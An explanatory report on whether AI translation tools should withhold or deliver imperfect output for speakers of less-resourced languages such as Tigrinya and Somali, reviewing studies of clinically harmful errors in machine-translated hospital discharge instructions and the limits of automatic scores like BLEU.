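# When AI should abstain and when it should give imperfect help to speakers of less-resourced languages

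## The choice between abstaining and imperfect help

AI systems now translate text and answer questions in hundreds of languages, but they do it much better in English and other major languages. They are weakest in less-resourced languages, which have little digital text and few translated texts for an AI system to learn from, even if many people speak them. In medicine and in emergencies, a wrong instruction can injure someone, and so can the lack of one. Speakers of less-resourced languages also tend to have the fewest alternatives. Hospitals, public agencies and AI companies therefore have to decide when a system should give imperfect help and when it should abstain, which means withholding an answer or translation because it may be unreliable.

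In an invented but ordinary case, a mother leaves a US emergency department shortly before midnight with her four-year-old son, who has a bacterial infection. She reads only Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The nurse gives her printed instructions in English to give the boy an antibiotic twice a day for seven days, and to bring him back at once if he breathes fast or cannot keep fluids down. The hospital's translator starts work in the morning, which is better than usual. A hospital may get a translation within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases, but most take several days (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*). The nurse has a translation tool on her screen that would produce a Tigrinya page in seconds.

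One possible mistake is to release a harmful text. Suppose the Tigrinya page has the word for "insecticide" where the English has "antibiotic". Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) repeatedly saw this error in Google Translate's output (*Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*). The mother may well leave the medicine in its box. The nurse cannot read Tigrinya and the mother cannot read English, so nobody in the room can compare the two pages.

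The opposite mistake is to withhold a useful text. Suppose the tool would have translated the page correctly, but the hospital has switched it off for Tigrinya. The boy starts to breathe fast, and the instruction to come back is on a page his mother cannot read. This mistake is harder to notice than a bad translation because there is no translated text to inspect later, and the hospital may never learn what happened.

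A single page can involve both mistakes. If the line about the medicine is wrong but the warning about breathing is right, releasing the whole page passes on the error, and withholding it keeps the warning from the reader.

Whether the AI system should abstain depends largely on the mother's fallback, meaning what she would do or receive without its help. She could have a telephone interpreter, a cousin who reads English, the English page or nothing. She could also use a free translation app on her own phone, in which case errors could still reach her but no nurse would see them. Martos and colleagues object both to settling for worse translations in less common languages and to leaving those languages out. They want better models instead, which seems right as a long-term aim but doesn't help the nurse decide what to do tonight.

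The mother has limited English proficiency in US legal and medical terms because English is not her main language and her ability to read, write, speak or understand it is limited. Under the federal definition in eCFR's *§ 92.4 Definitions*, a person may manage spoken English and still have limited proficiency in reading. So a good conversation in English at the bedside is poor evidence that she can use the page.

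### What makes a language less-resourced

Researchers use the label "low-resource" loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, an index of the resources available for 8,168 languages, count 1,073 languages that research papers describe with that label or a similar one. These languages range from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. According to *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), definitions of the term draw on politics and money, human and digital resources, existing data and technology, and how much say speakers have in what engineers build for them. All of these affect a language's prospects, but the text available to train a system affects the current quality of its translations most directly.

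The best-known classification of languages by available data comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. For each language, they counted Wikipedia pages to measure plain text, and datasets in two large research catalogues to measure labelled data. In labelled data, people have added the output a system should learn to produce, such as a translation. They used these counts to sort languages into six classes.

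| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Wallisian |
| 1 | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
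| 4 | Much plain text, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Much of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Classes 0 to 2 hold almost 98% of these languages and about 2.3 billion speakers.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of data. In a comparison by Joshi and colleagues, Dutch had about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Somali had about 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. In the newer index by Massoud and Ahmadi, Welsh and Basque score high for their size because institutions and communities have invested in them. Malay gets only 24 points out of 100, although the index lists it as having roughly 250 million speakers. Much of that gap arises because researchers record most data from the Malay-Indonesian group under the code for Indonesian, which ranks 11th. When a language is looked up in such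 an index, it therefore helps to check which neighbouring labels its data might be under.

The classes are also coarse, and they date from 2020. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) gives Slovene and Sinhala, the national languages of Slovenia and Sri Lanka, as examples of class 0, which also includes languages with almost no written record online. Languages can move between classes over time. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers "low-resourced" to "low resource" because the word should describe a state that work can change, and cites Arabic as a language that is no longer low-resourced.

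Tigrinya still has little translation data. Gaim and Park (2025), in *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya*, estimate that it has about 10 million native speakers, yet most of the translation studies they surveyed had fewer than 20,000 pairs of matching sentences. Joshi and colleagues estimate that a competitive translation system needs millions. The existing Tigrinya material is mostly news, and Gaim and Park list healthcare among the gaps in coverage.

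### How software translates, and what goes wrong with little data

Machine translation is translation by software without a human translator. The software may be a dedicated translation model, which engineers build for that one job. In its usual form it works like this:

1. The software cuts the English sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. A part called the encoder turns each token into a long list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. "Mass" gets different numbers next to "lung" than next to "church".
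3. A part called the decoder uses these numbers to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to begin the Tigrinya sentence, and outputs a likely one.
4. The decoder repeats the computation, now also taking in the Tigrinya tokens so far, until it outputs a marker for the end.

During training, engineers run the model on sentences paired with human translations, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal values to make those translations more likely.

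The software may also be a large language model, the kind behind general chatbots. Its main training task is to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of which has no translation beside it. The user supplies an instruction and the English page, and the model continues with Tigrinya tokens. It can also answer a question directly in Tigrinya, but then there is no English original to check the answer against. At the Seattle hospital where Martos and colleagues worked, the informatics leaders strongly preferred a dedicated translation model because they feared that a large language model would add invented content. The two kinds of model have since become less distinct technically. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes translation systems of both designs that a team at Meta built on the same large language model.

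A model can only reproduce connections for which its training text gave some evidence. General text may often use "mass" to mean a collection of things and never to mean a lump in the body. Nigatu and colleagues suggest that this is why "mass" was translated as "collection" in Amharic, a language related to Tigrinya, and a similar gap could explain why "stool" was translated as a seat. Models leave other medical terms in English, spell out their English sounds in the local script, or omit them.

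Tigrinya's grammar makes the shortage worse. The language builds many forms from one root by changing the vowels between its consonants, so that *säbärä* means "he broke" and *sibur* means "broken". It also attaches endings, so *bet* is "house" and *betka* is "your house", said to a man. A small collection of text therefore contains many of these forms only once or not at all.

Training on many languages together helps because patterns carry over from one language to another, but it helps more with reading than with writing. Models can often interpret text in a language with little data and still fail to produce it reliably, which Alastruey and colleagues call a generation bottleneck. Their system handles about 1,600 languages as input and about 1,200 as output, but the standard for both is "non-trivial performance", which is far lower than a safe dosing instruction requires. The mother needs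 a page written in Tigrinya, and a tool that interprets her questions well may still write that page badly.

The bad page can read well because fluency and accuracy depend on different data. A model can learn to write natural Tigrinya from almost any Tigrinya text, such as news articles. To match the English, it also needs evidence of which Tigrinya words correspond to which English ones, and there is very little of that for medicine. Where that evidence is missing, the decoder still outputs whichever token scores as likely, so the sentence about insecticide can be grammatical even if its meaning is wrong. The failure can be worse for languages with even less text. Alastruey and colleagues report that many systems produce output that looks fluent but is unintelligible or unrelated to the language the user asked for.

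### From full service to refusal

The nurse has more options than releasing the page or keeping it back. Full service, at one end of the range, means the tool delivers the Tigrinya page just as it would a Spanish one. That requires Tigrinya to be a verified language, meaning that the system has passed a stated test in it for a stated task. A vendor's list of supported languages is much weaker evidence. Massoud and Ahmadi treat such lists as claimed coverage, and found only 210 of their 8,168 languages in any of the nine multilingual test sets they checked. The task matters too, since a good score on news articles does not verify a system for discharge instructions.

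A medical test also needs a standard for which errors count. A clinically impactful error is a translation error that reviewers judge likely to delay care, impair care or harm the patient. Martos and colleagues use a five-point scale on which the three worst grades meet this standard. The translation of "changes in sensation" after surgery as "changes in poetry" received the middle of those three grades. Reviewers judge the text, so an error can count even if no patient was harmed. The measured rates of clinically impactful errors differ widely between languages.

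An organisation can use test results to set a language gate, a rule that lets a system perform a task only in the languages verified for that task. The gate might let the system translate discharge pages only into Spanish, but still let it translate directions to the car park into Tigrinya.

The next option is service with a warning. The mother gets the whole page, with a notice that a machine translated it and may have made mistakes. This is degraded help, meaning an answer or translation that is delivered even though it is known to be less reliable than the same service in a major language. The notice has to be in correct Tigrinya, so a person should write it in advance. Even then, it does not show her which lines to doubt.

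With partial service, the tool provides only the lines that are likely to be right and abstains on the rest. A person or a program has to decide which lines those are. Quality estimation software predicts how good a translation is without a correct translation to compare it with. Back-translation means translating the output back into the source language, so that the nurse, who cannot read Tigrinya, can look for errors in English. A page that lacks the line about the medicine can look complete, so the gaps need to be visible.

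The hospital can also give the page to a qualified human translator, someone who has demonstrated skill in both written languages, including specialist terms, and follows professional ethics. The translator can start from the English or do post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation before anyone uses it. eCFR counts automated translation as machine translation only if no qualified human translator has assisted or reviewed it, so a page that one has properly reviewed is not legally machine translation. The hospital can combine this with other options. For example, an interpreter could go through the page with the mother by telephone tonight, and the corrected Tigrinya version could follow in the morning.

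At the far end, the tool delivers nothing, which people often call refusal. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates safety refusal, where answering would be unsafe even if the model could do it well, from abstention, where the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. When someone asks for help poisoning someone, a safety refusal aims to keep the information from them. The mother should get the information she needs, so a system that abstains still has a reason to point her to an interpreter or to the passages that are safe to release.

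*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, uses "abstention" for both cases and even for a cautious answer with a disclaimer, which this report counts as degraded help. It describes the decision as a function r(x, y) that runs from 0, where the system delivers output y for request x, to 1, where it withholds it. The function depends on three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the request is, how confident the model is in the output, and how well the request and output fit human values. The system withholds the output if any score is 0 and delivers it if all are 1. For other scores, the designer chooses how to combine them, and the result can be a partial answer.

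For the discharge page, the request is answerable and nobody objects to it, so whether the tool abstains depends on the model's confidence. But none of the three scores measures what other help the mother has if the tool abstains. At the same confidence, the result is the same whether she has an interpreter on the line or nobody at all, so whoever sets the error rate at which the tool abstains has to account for that help separately.

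## Measuring error rates in translated medical instructions

A hospital can measure a translation tool's error rate by running English instructions through it and asking bilingual readers to mark the errors and judge how each one could affect a patient. The error rate is the share of texts with at least one clinically impactful error. The same tool can look safe or dangerous depending on which texts the hospital picks, how it divides them, who marks the errors, and what it compares the result with.

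### A test in four languages

The test by Martos and colleagues is a useful example because it used instructions that families had received and scored professional translations the same way as the AI's. The team took 34 sets of discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital issued between May 2023 and May 2024, ranging from 76 to 1,177 words, with a median of 243. Professional translators and Azure AI Translator, Microsoft's dedicated translation model, each translated all 34 into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali.

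The team first tried to improve the model by giving it the hospital's professionally translated leaflets, 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. The vendor had not enabled this kind of adaptation for Somali. In a small blinded check, only the Vietnamese output improved, so the team used the adapted model for Vietnamese and the standard model for the other languages.

The team divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Two professional translators per language, who had not produced any of the translations, practised together on six sets of instructions and then scored about half the sections each. They saw the English next to the translation but did not know whether a person or the software had written the translation. The same rater scored the human and software versions of each section, so that differences in strictness between raters would not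 favour either version.

Each section got four scores from 1 to 5. Fluency covered grammar and clarity. Adequacy measured whether the content was complete, accurate and right for the context, and meaning measured whether the substance and connotations survived. The fourth score, severity, determined whether an error counted as clinically impactful. When a translator could not judge the medical effect, two paediatricians decided.

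| Language | Flawed sections, AI | Flawed sections, professional | Flawed whole instructions, AI | Flawed whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82.4% | 38.2% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97.1% | 32.4% |

"Flawed" here means that the text had a clinically impactful error. In Somali, only 12 of the 148 machine-translated sections and one of the 34 complete instructions were free of such errors. Releasing only those parts would have left Somali families with very little to read.

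Professional translators also made such errors, in about one in eight Somali sections and more than half of the complete Chinese instructions. A limit of zero such errors would therefore rule out human translators as well as the software. The gap between their error rates is a more useful measure. By section, it was 79 percentage points in Somali, 32 in Chinese, 27 in Vietnamese and zero in Spanish.

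The Chinese result counts against the idea that errors simply follow from a lack of data. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, class both Chinese and Vietnamese as high-resource because each makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers use to train models. Martos and colleagues point instead to the differences between English and Chinese sentence structure. The Chinese raters may also have been stricter, since they found more errors in the professional translations than raters for any other language did. Martos and colleagues warn that differences between raters limit comparisons between languages. But strict raters don't explain why the software did so much worse than professional translators in Chinese. A hospital therefore still needs to run the test for languages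 with plenty of available text.

### Sentences, sections and whole pages

Error rates are higher for whole sets of instructions than for sections because one flawed section makes the whole set count as flawed. The 34 sets contained 148 sections, an average of 4.35 each. If a share p of sections is flawed and the flaws fall at random, a set of n sections has at least one flawed section with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the professional Somali translations, p is 0.13, which gives about 45%. The actual figure was 32.4% because the 19 flawed sections were concentrated in 11 sets.

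When errors cluster on the same pages, section error rates can also hide a difference between two translators. In Spanish, the software and the professionals each produced 10 flawed sections, but the software's were spread over eight pages and the professionals' over four. Their section error rates are identical, but twice as many families would have received a flawed page from the software. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

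The unit that matters depends on what the hospital can release. A nurse who has to hand over the whole page or nothing needs the page rate, but if staff can hold back a single passage, the section rate is more useful. Longer pages have more room for errors, so page rates are only comparable between tools that translated the same pages.

Error rates look most reassuring when they are counted by sentence. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, ran 100 emergency department instructions through Google Translate and scored all 647 sentences. They judged 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones accurate, and found potential for clinically significant harm in 2% of the Spanish and 8% of the Chinese. But that 8% means 50 potentially harmful Chinese sentences across 100 pages. With about 6.5 sentences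 to a page, the formula above suggests that around 40% of the Chinese pages had at least one. Much of the gap between this 8% and the 88% in Seattle therefore comes from the unit of counting.

### Which texts go into the test

Real instructions contain typing mistakes and abbreviations. In Khoong and colleagues' sample, one clinician typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", which became a patch on the back in the Spanish translation and a spot in the Chinese. Someone reading the English would probably have guessed what the clinician meant. Spelling and grammar mistakes multiplied the odds of an inaccurate translation by 2.6 in both languages, an effect that a test on corrected text would miss.

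The rate of harmful errors also depends on what the instructions cover. In the same data, 16% of the Chinese sentences about medication were potentially harmful, twice the rate for all sentences. Khoong and colleagues deliberately included more instructions with medication changes than a random sample would have. That is a sensible way to find dangerous errors, but it probably makes the overall rate higher than it would be for typical emergency department instructions.

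Testing only short, simple phrases overstates a translation tool's accuracy. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, a 2016 pilot study, "Stop smoking" got full marks in both Spanish and Chinese, while harder sentences scored lower. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, tested 20 stock phrases that clinicians often write at discharge. Google Translate kept the meaning in 94% of ratings for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 82.5% for Korean, 81.7% for Chinese, 77.5% for Vietnamese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. Even on stock phrases, the tool failed in almost half of the Armenian ratings, and one translation told patients to take an anti-tank missile for pain. Tagalog, which Anyaegbuna and colleagues class as low-resource, scored higher than Chinese.

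*Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) also used standardised material, 20 instructions for common childhood conditions. In Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, both tools scored about as well as professional translators. In Haitian Creole, potentially clinically significant errors appeared in 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations, 23.3% of Google Translate's and 8.3% of the professionals'. The gap between these figures and the 92% for Somali doesn't show that translation into Haitian Creole is much safer, because the texts, tools and raters all differed. Instructions typed in a hurry might well have produced more errors in Haitian Creole too.

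Of the 34 real instructions from Seattle, 27 were entirely template text and only six were entirely free text. The Seattle error rates are therefore a rough guide at best for a hospital where nurses write most of the page themselves. Such a hospital should draw its test pages from its own files and leave the mistakes in.

### Who does the marking

Most of these studies used professional translators or interpreters. Taira and colleagues wanted to know what an ordinary reader would understand, so they recruited 20 native speakers and excluded anyone who worked in health care or languages. The volunteers read each phrase in their own language and explained it in English to a researcher, who judged how serious any misunderstanding was. The results were close to those of Khoong and colleagues. The Spanish translations were judged inaccurate in 6% of ratings, compared with 8% of sentences in the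 earlier study, and the Chinese figures were 18% and 19%.

This is weak evidence for Taira and colleagues' view that patients and professionals judge machine translation alike, because the two groups read different texts. The volunteers could also read English and had lived in the United States for an average of 23 years, so they could often work out the original English from a clumsy literal translation, which a mother who reads only Tigrinya can't do. Some languages also had very few volunteers. The Armenian figure comes from two people who rated 20 phrases each, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 71%.

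Showing raters the English original makes omissions easier to catch. If a translation leaves out a sentence about rescue medication and still reads smoothly, only someone with the original will notice. Hiding the English puts raters closer to the patient's position and makes it obvious when the translation doesn't make sense on its own. A hospital could reasonably use both methods, with different raters for each.

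Khoong and colleagues used a third method, back-translation, in which bilingual translators put Google Translate's output back into English and clinicians judged the medical risk from that English. A translator may correct an error in the process without flagging it. When the clinicians found a sentence inaccurate, a second translator checked that the error came from Google Translate. Sentences judged accurate got no such check, so any bias from back-translation would make Google Translate look better than it was.

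The number of raters per text matters more for machine translations than for human ones. In *Labadain-MedQA* (de Jesus and Nunes, 2026), two health professionals scored translations into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. Their agreement coefficient for medical accuracy was 0.86 for human translations and 0.73 for a large language model's, where 1 is perfect agreement. If two qualified raters disagree more often about machine translations, a single rater's score for them is less reliable, and in Seattle each section had one main rater.

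These raters judge the instructions without having to follow them at home. According to Slator's trade press report *Research Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, some researchers want to measure whether patients can identify the safe thing to do after reading their instructions. That would catch translations that are correct but too difficult for patients to understand. It would also be harder to do in a language with few local speakers, which is probably one reason hospitals use expert raters instead.

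Unless a test also includes professional translations, nobody can tell whether a machine translation's poor score reflects the tool, a strict rater or a badly written original. In UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong argues for comparing machine translation with an English page instead, because English is what most patients who need a translation receive. That comparison shows whether the tool is better than what the patient would otherwise get, but much of the existing data compares the tool with professional translations, which shows whether it could replace a translator.

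### Newer systems in widely spoken languages

Results for Spanish have been good for some time, and newer systems have improved on them. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the review *Beyond translation* reports the study's accuracy figures as about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. Potentially harmful errors affected at most 6% of instruction sets. At 90% accuracy, a page of six sentences has nearly an even chance of containing an inaccurate one, so most of these errors must have been harmless.

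Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested Anthropic's large language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 randomly chosen free-text instructions from a Boston hospital. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters gave its translations average scores between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 in every category. One reviewer marked down a single page for its Spanish term for "concussion", which the team later decided was acceptable.

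This result is about as good as possible, but with no confirmed failure in 100 pages, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The team had also refined its instructions to the model on earlier batches from the same hospital, so a nurse who pastes a page into a public chatbot may get a worse translation. The test included no professional translations, although that matters less than usual with scores this high.

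*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (May 2026) is the most recent comparison with humans. Google Translate, ChatGPT-4o and professional medical interpreters each translated 53 real instructions into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese, with the original typing mistakes left in. Both tools were noninferior to the professionals on adequacy, meaning and severity in all three languages. Noninferior usually means that the machine's average score is unlikely to be worse than the professionals' by more than a margin fixed beforehand. On fluency, both tools were inferior in Spanish and Portuguese but not in Chinese. The raters often mistook machine translations for professional ones, so the blinding probably worked. In Seattle, raters may well have guessed which Somali translations came from a machine, because their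 fluency averaged only 2.08 out of 5.

The May 2026 test allowed a generous margin of half a point on a five-point scale, compared with 0.2 in Seattle. If the machine matches the professionals on seven pages out of eight, and on the eighth its severity score falls from 5 (no effect on care) to 1 (harm to the patient), the average falls by half a point. With a margin of 0.2, the same thing could happen on one page in 20. An average can't rule out rare, serious errors at either margin, so a hospital should look first at the count of clinically significant errors. The researchers counted these and found no significant difference between the tools and the professionals, but with only 53 pages per language, a rise from two flawed pages to seven could still fail to reach statistical significance.

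The two results for Chinese are opposite. The studies tested different tools on different pages, and the human standard may have been lower in the May 2026 test, because it used interpreters, who mainly work with speech, while the Seattle hospital used professional translators. The margin doesn't explain the difference, since the Seattle software trailed the professionals by 0.91 points on severity in Chinese and would have failed either test. On balance, the newer results from two separate teams suggest that the Seattle figure for Chinese reflects one product more than what good systems can now do. The figure still matters for any hospital that uses that product.

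### Less-resourced languages

Evidence is much scarcer beyond the major languages. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. A physician wrote four sets of instructions for the study, each 65 to 109 words long. One professional translator per language scored the translations without knowing which tool had produced them.

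In Albanian, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.75 out of 5 and Google Translate 3.19. Google Translate and Copilot each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian sets, and ChatGPT-4 in none. Four sets without harmful text are weak evidence that ChatGPT-4 is safe, because even if half of its Albanian pages were harmful, there would be a one in 16 chance of finding none in four. The Vietnamese translator found no harmful text from any of the three tools, whereas the Seattle raters found clinically impactful errors in 41% of Vietnamese sections. The translator's finding is too weak to overturn the Seattle result, because it comes from four short, carefully written pages rather than 34 real ones, and the tools were different.

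Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested four much newer models, each from a different company: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Each model translated 22 vaccine and cancer leaflets into eight languages, including Haitian Creole and Tagalog, and then translated the results back into English. A program called LaBSE converted the original and back-translated English into lists of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, on a scale from 0 to 1. No human rated the output. Haitian Creole scored 0.955, Tagalog 0.950 and Spanish 0.954. The researchers conclude that frontier models reliably preserve medical meaning in both high- and low-resource languages.

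That conclusion goes further than the method allows. Anyaegbuna and colleagues say that such scores may miss an invented dose, or "do not take" in place of "take". A hospital needs to find these errors. Professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 when the models translated them back into English, while Claude Opus 4.5's own translations averaged 0.987. It seems more likely that the method gives higher scores to wording that is easy to turn back into English, whether or not a patient would understand it, than that the model translates better than professionals. Comparing the machine output directly with professional translations gave less even results across languages, with high-resource languages ahead by 0.879 to 0.837 on another automatic score.

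The test still provides some evidence. The scores hardly changed when a different company's model did the translating back, and that model would be unlikely to recover the original meaning from a page of invented words. So current models probably no longer produce gross nonsense in Haitian Creole, at least for public leaflets that may have been in their training text. The share of their Haitian Creole discharge instructions that could injure someone is still unknown.

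Automatic scores are also weaker in languages with unsettled spelling, because many of them count how much of the output matches a human translation. De Jesus and Nunes raised the machine's score on one such measure from 23.5 to 26.7 just by removing accents, apostrophes and hyphens from the Tetun texts, which did not improve the translations.

Their human scores are more informative. A professional translator and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large language model from Google, each translated 100 short medical texts into Tetun. The two health professionals, who did not know which was which, gave the human versions 4.53 out of 5 for medical accuracy and Gemini's 4.18, a real but modest gap. In Seattle, the software had trailed professional translators by almost two points on meaning in Somali. The comparison is loose because the Tetun texts were study flashcards and general patient information, and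 an average doesn't show how many translations were dangerous. Gemini was also given ten worked examples of medical translation and a second pass to correct the spelling.

Part of the improvement may come from the kind of model. *OpenWHO* (2025), a comparison on health documents, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash beat NLLB, Meta's dedicated translation model, in every less-resourced language tested, by an average of 4.8 points on a 100-point score of matching characters and words. Every system still did 7 to 12 points worse in these languages than in major ones. The Seattle hospital chose a dedicated model out of caution, which may have made its Somali translations less accurate.

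Jue (2026), an emergency physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, reports much worse results from a small test. Jue gave the hospital's translators phrases that Google Translate and ChatGPT had produced, without the English originals, and asked them to translate the phrases. In Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, the translators found phrases that made no sense and words that don't exist. Jue gives no error rates and doesn't name the version of ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the test how common these failures are. It does show that staff at a large hospital still encountered them shortly before February 2026.

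The table lists the newest test with human raters for each language. It leaves out *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025), which included Somali and Armenian, because that study tested post-editing.

| Language | Newest test | System | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Chinese | *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* | ChatGPT-4o, Google Translate | 53 real instructions |
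| Russian | Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | Emergency instructions |
| Albanian, Vietnamese | Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Google Translate (2024) | 4 short instructions |
| Tetun | de Jesus and Nunes | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 general medical texts |
| Haitian Creole | Brewster and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | 20 standardised instructions |
| Tagalog, Korean, Farsi, Armenian | Taira and colleagues | Google Translate (about 2019) | 20 stock phrases |
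| Somali, with error rates | Martos and colleagues | Azure AI Translator | 34 real instructions |
| Somali, Amharic, Tigrinya, without error rates | Jue | ChatGPT, Google Translate | Phrases |

All the chatbots in the table have newer successors. This hardly matters for Spanish, because older systems already did well and there is no sign that newer ones do worse. In less-resourced languages, the old error rates are probably higher than those of the best current models, but nobody can say by how much. No published test appears to have had people score a current frontier model on real discharge instructions in Somali, Haitian Creole or Tigrinya. Human translators have consistently done better than machines in Somali, Haitian Creole and Tetun, with a different system tested in each language.

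Jue's test and the work of Nigatu and colleagues give the nurse in the emergency department warnings about the Tigrinya page, but no error rate. Her hospital could measure one if it could find raters, though it would need more pages than most of these studies used. To be 95% confident that fewer than one page in 20 has a clinically impactful error, it would have to check 59 pages and find no such error. The professional translators in Seattle would almost certainly not have met that standard even in Spanish, where four of their 34 pages had a clinically impactful error.

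## Identifying the errors that can injure a patient

Before a hospital can count flawed pages, someone has to decide which errors could injure a patient, because most couldn't. In *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance*, Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) recorded 32 primary care visits with Spanish-speaking patients and found an average of 27 interpreting errors per visit. They rated only 7.1% of the errors, or about two per visit, as moderately or highly significant for the patient's care. In one, a doctor said to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours and the interpreter said every four, which raises the daily maximum from 4 grams of the painkiller to 6. An interpreter who made half as many errors, but more of this kind, would be more dangerous.

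### Why average scores miss dangerous errors

Marking translations by hand is slow and expensive, so developers usually score them with software. The best-known score is BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, describes the calculation:

1. The program counts how many single words in the machine translation also appear in the human one. It does the same for sequences of two, three and four words.
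2. It converts the four counts into shares and averages them. The usual average is the geometric mean, so one low share pulls the result down.
3. It lowers the score if the machine translation is shorter than the human one. Otherwise a tool could score well by producing only a few safe words.

The result runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match.

BLEU gives every matching word the same weight, whether or not it names the medicine, so it can score a dangerous translation above a correct one. Suppose the human translation is "Give him the antibiotic twice a day for seven days", and the machine translation differs only in having "insecticide" for "antibiotic". It matches nine of the ten words, seven of the nine two-word sequences, five of the eight three-word sequences and three of the seven four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of 66. "Give him the antibiotic two times daily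 for seven days" is correct but scores only 38. BLEU also pools the matches from all the sentences in a test, so one such error among thousands of words hardly changes the total.

BLEU works well for its original purpose of giving developers a cheap way to tell good ideas from bad ones. Papineni reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with human ratings for translations into English from Arabic, Chinese, French and Spanish. But a score can rank whole systems well without revealing a single translated line that puts a child at risk.

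Comparing BLEU scores between languages is also risky. In the test by Anyaegbuna and colleagues, scores ranged from 15.5 to 54.3, and Chinese scored lowest largely because its script divides into words differently. The human translation used as the reference can also distort the score. *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored translations of medical summaries against professional ones, but the professional Arabic translations had started as AI drafts that a translator then reviewed. A tool could score well against them partly because it resembles the software that produced the drafts.

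Newer scores are designed to compare meaning. COMET, for example, is a model trained to predict human ratings. Such scores agree with people more often than BLEU does, but *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) notes that they are unreliable at detecting wrong numbers and names, to which BLEU is more sensitive. Combining the two approaches helped. Even so, a hospital would need to know that the combined score works in its patients' languages, and there is reason to doubt that it does. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) examined BERTScore, another meaning-based score, in two West African languages. BERTScore rated different sentences in the same language as more than 99% alike, so it could barely separate good translations from bad ones. In Hausa, every automatic score ranked Claude first, but human raters preferred GPT-4o.

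A University of Colorado team compared automatic scores with clinicians' reviews of AI-translated Spanish discharge instructions. The scores frequently missed wrong medication instructions, omitted advice about when to come back, and errors of negation and urgency (Lammert, 2026, *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*). *WER is Unaware* (2025) found a similar weakness in scores for transcripts of conversations with patients. BLEU and other word-matching scores were the worst at separating dangerous errors from harmless ones, and no family of scores did it reliably.

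### Rating severity separately

The alternative is to have people rate the severity of errors, as Martos and colleagues did. In a review of recent research, *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, Briva-Iglesias (2026) describes a shift in this direction, away from general fluency scores.

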